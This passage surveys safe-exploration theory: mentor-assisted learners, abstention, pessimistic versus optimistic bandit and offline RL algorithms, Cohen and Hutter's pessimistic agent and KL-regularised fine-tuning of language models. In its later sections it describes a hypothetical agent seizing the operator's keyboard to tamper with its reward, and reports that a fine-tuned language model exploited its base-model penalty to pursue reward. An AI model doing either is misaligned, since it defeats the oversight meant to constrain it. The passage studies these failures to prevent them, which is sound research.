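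*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of how similar situations are instead of a list of hypotheses. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in its round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Small risks add up, so a risk of 0.0001 per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The learner never sees the probabilities and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

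Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's, so it is never more than 1. The usual goal in learning theory is regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues need total regret to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer, and they want the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor to shrink too.

Their first result, a negative one, is that in general any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. A learner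 that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections and makes about 450,000 mistakes, which leaves it about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The positive result requires two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, when mistakes are harmless. Second, the problem satisfies "local generalization", which means that if the mentor would choose an action in situation x′, taking that action in situation x is at most L‖x − x′‖ riskier than following the mentor in x.

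The algorithm runs an ordinary learning method on the mentor's answers and occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep improving. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. The total risk is small because the learning method keeps mistakes rare and the distance test keeps each one nearly harmless. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure distances between situations. Bayesian agents with a mentor instead need a prior that includes the true environment.

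In this model, the learner's actions could affect which situations it met later, but regret compared the learner with the mentor only in those situations, so it left out the harm of reaching worse situations than the mentor would have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no restarts and irreversible actions. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. A learner that enters a trap therefore keeps losing reward relative to the mentor for the rest of the run.

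Plaut and colleagues split this regret into a part from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and a part from reaching worse states. A single wrong step can lose up to T, the reward of the whole run, but it matters only if it changes where the learner ends up. They show that regret is at most (T + 1) times the bound on total risk in the catastrophe problem. If that risk shrinks as the run gets longer, regret grows more slowly than T.

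The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Order | n = 1, a million rounds | n = 10, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk of catastrophe (2024) | T^{−1/(2n+1)} | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions to the mentor (2024) | T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Regret in reward (2025) | T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} | 32,000 | 530,000 |
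| Questions to the mentor (2025) | T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} | 32,000 | 530,000 |

With ten dimensions, the learner asks in more than half the rounds and may still lose half the reward. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the learner would no longer have to cover every region by asking. They also note that reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem.

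Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is also weaker than Kosoy's in one respect, because it compares the learner with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy. If the mentor is careless or mediocre, the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a learner without a mentor. In each round it can abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They point out that algorithms with a safe fallback generally avoid violations by assuming a limit on the damage from one round and a known amount of slack in the baseline. In the five-armed example, nine baseline rounds were enough to offset any single trial. If a single trial can lose any amount, no finite number of baseline rounds is enough.

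One approach replaces the limit on damage with an assumption about how quickly damage can grow. It assumes that the existing policy does well in familiar situations and that the policy's reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. The learner follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, and only where its data don't already show that the policy does harm. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

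Two theorems show why the learner needs the trusted region and when the region isn't enough. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance from familiar ones infinite, a learner that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, at a distance that grows with the length of the run, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In that case, trying the policy even once might lose more than the learner could gain over the whole run, while a learner that always abstains may miss a policy that would have been safe throughout.

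## Pessimism as a check and pessimism as a goal

A conservative bandit algorithm selects actions with an optimistic rule and uses a pessimistic estimate only to reject those that are too risky. A rejection is temporary, because rounds in which the algorithm falls back on the baseline policy refill its safety budget. The algorithm therefore keeps exploring, unlike a learner that always abstains.

Other agents make pessimism their objective. They choose the action or policy with the highest worst-case value, and this rule gives them no reason to try an action whose worst case looks poor.

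### How an agent gets stuck

In the running example, the baseline has a known average reward of 0.5, and every other arm has a lower bound of zero. An agent that plays the arm with the highest lower bound therefore plays the baseline. This gives it no information about the other arms, so it plays the baseline again in every later round. It loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, and it would still play the baseline if another arm gave a reward of 1 every time.

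Conservative UCB starts with the same lower bounds. In the idealised run described earlier, it had lost about 300 by its last fallback at around round 3,200, close to the 320 the stuck agent would have lost by then. After that, Conservative UCB can play the better arm freely, while the stuck agent goes on losing 0.1 per round.

Some initial data on every arm doesn't fully solve the problem. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study customers who choose between two products after reading all earlier reviews. Each product starts with N₀ reviews, and every customer picks the product with the higher lower bound. If the products differ in quality by no more than about 1/√N₀, the probability that no customer ever buys the better one is of order 1/√N₀. This happens when the better product's first reviews are unluckily bad and the other product's lower bound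 stays higher. The probability doesn't shrink as more customers arrive, so expected regret grows in proportion to their number.

Customers who simply pick the higher average fail at a similar rate. Neither group has a reason to return to a product it has underrated. A small share of optimists is enough to correct this. Banihashem and colleagues show that if a fixed fraction q of customers are strongly optimistic, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of customers, divided by q. The optimists' purchases also give the pessimists the reviews they need.

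### Why the worst case works for fixed data

The case for pessimism is much stronger when the agent can't collect more data. Suppose a company has records of its past actions and must now choose one action permanently. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If the records contain 1,000 plays of the best action and one play of each of ten others, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average would then choose one whose expected reward is only 0.25.

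Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. The error in each average is zero in expectation, but the agent uses the same data to estimate the rewards and to choose an action, so it tends to choose one whose average is too high by chance.

A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty b(a) from each action's average reward before comparing the actions. With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use and δ = 0.01, the best action's score falls from 0.5 to 0.44. An action with a single record has a penalty of 1.96, so it scores −0.96 even if its recorded reward was 1.

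Let a* be the best action, â the agent's choice and μ̂ the recorded averages. If no average is off by more than its penalty, then

$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(a^*)-b(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\,b(a^*)$$

The agent therefore loses at most 2b(a*), which is about 0.12 here. The number of poorly recorded alternatives hardly matters, because only the penalty on the best action appears in the bound. The argument also works with any other action in place of a*, so the agent does nearly as well as any well-recorded action.

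Jin and colleagues extend this to environments with states. Their algorithm plans backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty at each step. Its loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of an episode.

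These results don't make pessimism the best rule for every data set. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in a plain bandit where the best action makes up more than half of the N records, the error from choosing the most frequent action can shrink exponentially with N, while their bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only like 1/√N. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all nearly optimal in worst-case regret, so that measure can't separate them. If the best action is also the one with the fewest records, no rule can reliably identify it.

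The advantage of pessimism is clearer when each rule is compared with the policy that produced the records. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) bounds how far the optimistic and pessimistic rules can each fall short of that policy. Suppose there are 9,600 records of the baseline and 100 of each of four alternatives. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for a single decision is about 0.1 for the optimistic rule and 0.014 for the pessimistic rule.

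### What changes when the agent can gather more

An optimist adds b(a) to each average instead of subtracting it. The same reasoning then gives

$$\mu(a^*)\ \le\ \hat\mu(a^*)+b(a^*)\ \le\ \hat\mu(\hat a)+b(\hat a)\ \le\ \mu(\hat a)+2\,b(\hat a)$$

The optimist loses at most 2b(â), which depends on the uncertainty about the action it chose, while the pessimist's bound depends on the uncertainty about the best action. With fixed data this is bad for the optimist, because it tends to choose actions with few records. But if the agent continues to act, each play of â shrinks b(â), so the optimist's bound improves whichever action it plays. The pessimist's bound improves only if it plays a*, which it never does in the running example.

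Sentenac and colleagues prove that this can make a pessimistic algorithm's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if it starts with data. In their worst case, the best arm has the fewest records and the other arms pay fixed amounts. If the algorithm doesn't choose the best arm in the first round, it never will, because the payoffs from the arm it plays instead never lower its estimate of that arm. With 100 records of the best arm, their lower bound on expected regret is 150 after 10,000 rounds and 15,000 after a million. For UCB with five arms, the corresponding figures are about 220 and 2,200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

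So pessimism is the better choice for short runs when the records cover the arms unevenly, while optimism is better for long runs. Sentenac and colleagues find no horizon at which pessimism has the better guarantee when the records cover all arms equally.

The OTO algorithm takes its design from conservative bandits. It plays the arm with the highest upper bound if a budget allows and the arm with the highest lower bound otherwise. The budget includes credit for the safe rounds still to come, similar to the checkpoint rule of Garcelon and colleagues. A tuning parameter sets how much the learner may lose. At zero, the budget is never positive, so the learner plays the arm with the highest lower bound in every round, and the lower bound becomes the objective instead of a check. In the reported experiments, values between 0.1 and 1 worked best.

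### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent for a much harder setting than a bandit. The environment never restarts, its response may depend on everything that has happened, and some actions may be irreversible. The agent begins with a countable list of possible world-models and a prior probability for each. The list need only contain the true model. The agent can also hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human.

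In each round, the agent ranks the world-models by their current probability and accepts them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold β, which has nothing to do with the ellipsoid radius of earlier sections. These are its credible models, 𝓜_t. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value,

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t}V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where V is the expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

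Suppose the three most likely models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them, and a cautious plan is worth 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.85, the set contains only the first two models, so the agent chooses the bold plan, which has a worst-case value of 0.8. With β = 0.95, the set also includes the third model, which lowers the bold plan's worst-case value to 0.1. The agent then chooses the cautious plan, although the bold one is worth nearly 0.8 on average.

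To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It computes what the mentor would earn if both were correct, and defers if this exceeds its worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.1. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero. To prevent this from happening indefinitely, the designers must always keep actual rewards above some small positive amount.

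### Matching the mentor without breaking precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually falls no more than an arbitrarily small amount below the mentor's. The mentor's decisions show the agent what happens under the mentor's policy, and in the long run all credible models predict this correctly. The worst-case value of copying the mentor then approaches its true value, so the agent never has to accept a lower one.

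The probability of deferring also approaches zero, but the agent may never stop asking. For example, an agent that asks with probability 1/t in round t will ask an unlimited number of questions. Neither theorem gives a rate.

Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Take the true world-model and change it so that all reward stops for good once E happens. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. If β is high enough to keep the altered model in the credible set, then any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any action with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it defers. The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least

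$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c_E is the altered model's prior probability divided by w. The designers don't have to define E, or even think of it. They only need an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise.

A 99% guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, β must be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that an initial period under the mentor's control can raise w considerably. If w rises to 0.5, the required β falls to 0.999995.

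The theorem also covers good events, so an agent that is sure not to cause an unprecedented disaster is equally unlikely to cause an unprecedented cure of similar complexity. It covers only actions that cause E immediately. An action that makes E likely later counts as a separate event, which may take more computation to recognise.

### Why conservative bandits can promise more

Conservative UCB approaches the best arm, while Cohen and Hutter's agent only has to do about as well as its mentor. If the mentor in the running example always plays the baseline, the agent can satisfy the theorem by earning 0.5 forever. At very high β it will do so, because under a mild condition, the probability that it ever takes an action the mentor never would goes to zero as β approaches 1.

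| | Conservative UCB | Cohen and Hutter's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible environments | separate arms with fixed means | any on a countable list, without restarts |
| Worst effect of one trial | a known, limited loss | the loss of all future reward |
| Source of new actions | an optimistic rule | the mentor or the worst-case policy |
| Guarantee | approaches the best arm at a known rate | at least matches the mentor in the limit |

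The second row matters most because a safety budget can cover a limited loss but not a trap. Cohen and Hutter note that traps rule out regret bounds for any agent in general environments, so their weaker guarantee isn't due only to their agent's caution.

But a worst-case maximiser can get stuck even in a harmless environment. The stuck agent was in an ordinary bandit, where no trial could do lasting damage. To approach the best action, an agent needs both a limit on the damage and a reason to experiment. Kosoy's learner does so despite traps because its advisor sometimes takes an action that is optimal in the long run.

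A mentor who experiments can help a pessimistic agent in the same way. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. They prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half of the time, at any level of pessimism, and so gets more reward than its mentor. The mentor's behaviour provides data on both actions, as the randomised baselines of Müller and colleagues do.

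### The case for a pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter expect their agent to outperform human mentors in practice. They argue informally that people often fail to notice patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence, and that an agent with β = 0.99 would exploit many of them. This argument is strong for improvements that the agent can infer from existing data, where worst-case reasoning works best, but it doesn't cover those that the agent could discover only by trying something new. The argument also depends on far less pessimism than the safety theorem requires in the example above, and an agent with β = 0.9999999 would exploit far fewer patterns.

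They also argue that the obvious stronger goal, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. It would require the agent to approach the best possible behaviour in every environment on its list. They had shown in earlier work that this rules out safe behaviour, because the agent would have to keep testing actions that might be disastrous.

Another argument concerns agents that tamper with their own rewards. Suppose an operator enters the agent's reward at a keyboard, and the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward measures the operator's satisfaction, or that it measures which keys are pressed. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses credible would expect little reward from seizing it, because the operator would be dissatisfied and reward would be low under the first hypothesis.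 Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as motivation and say that reassuring arguments of this kind need more rigour.

In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) suggests that the keyboard argument needs a much lower β than the safety theorem does. He also concedes that the agent may not be very useful if it is pessimistic enough for people to trust. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah warns that such an agent might end up always deferring. The theorem on deferring rules this out in the limit for any fixed β, but it doesn't bound how long that takes, so the agent could still defer for most of any practical lifetime.

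### From pessimistic values to pessimistic imitation

The later paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a common way to restrain language models during reinforcement learning. Developers penalise the model for departing from a base model, which has learned to predict what people would write. The penalty measures how much evidence, on average, the model's actions would give that they didn't come from the base model.

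Cohen and colleagues prove that this restraint can fail if the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor of trusted people. Suppose something simple happens for the first time. The predictor has no data on how people act afterwards, so it can't rule out that they would start to maximise the agent's reward. If this hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe, the predictor gives it a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent can adopt the behaviour for a total penalty of about 100 bits. A limit of 0.01 bits per action would allow 10,000 bits over a million actions. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened remain possible.

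In the 2020 safety theorem, the agent avoided new events because it couldn't rule out that they would end all reward. In this proof, however, a new event gives the agent more freedom because the predictor can't rule out that people would respond to it by pursuing reward. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, the fine-tuned model did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

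As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when it is uncertain what the trusted person would do. They summarise the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent still maximises reward, so pessimism again limits its actions instead of being its objective. The ideal imitator would take too much computation to run, and they had no way to test the proposal in practice.
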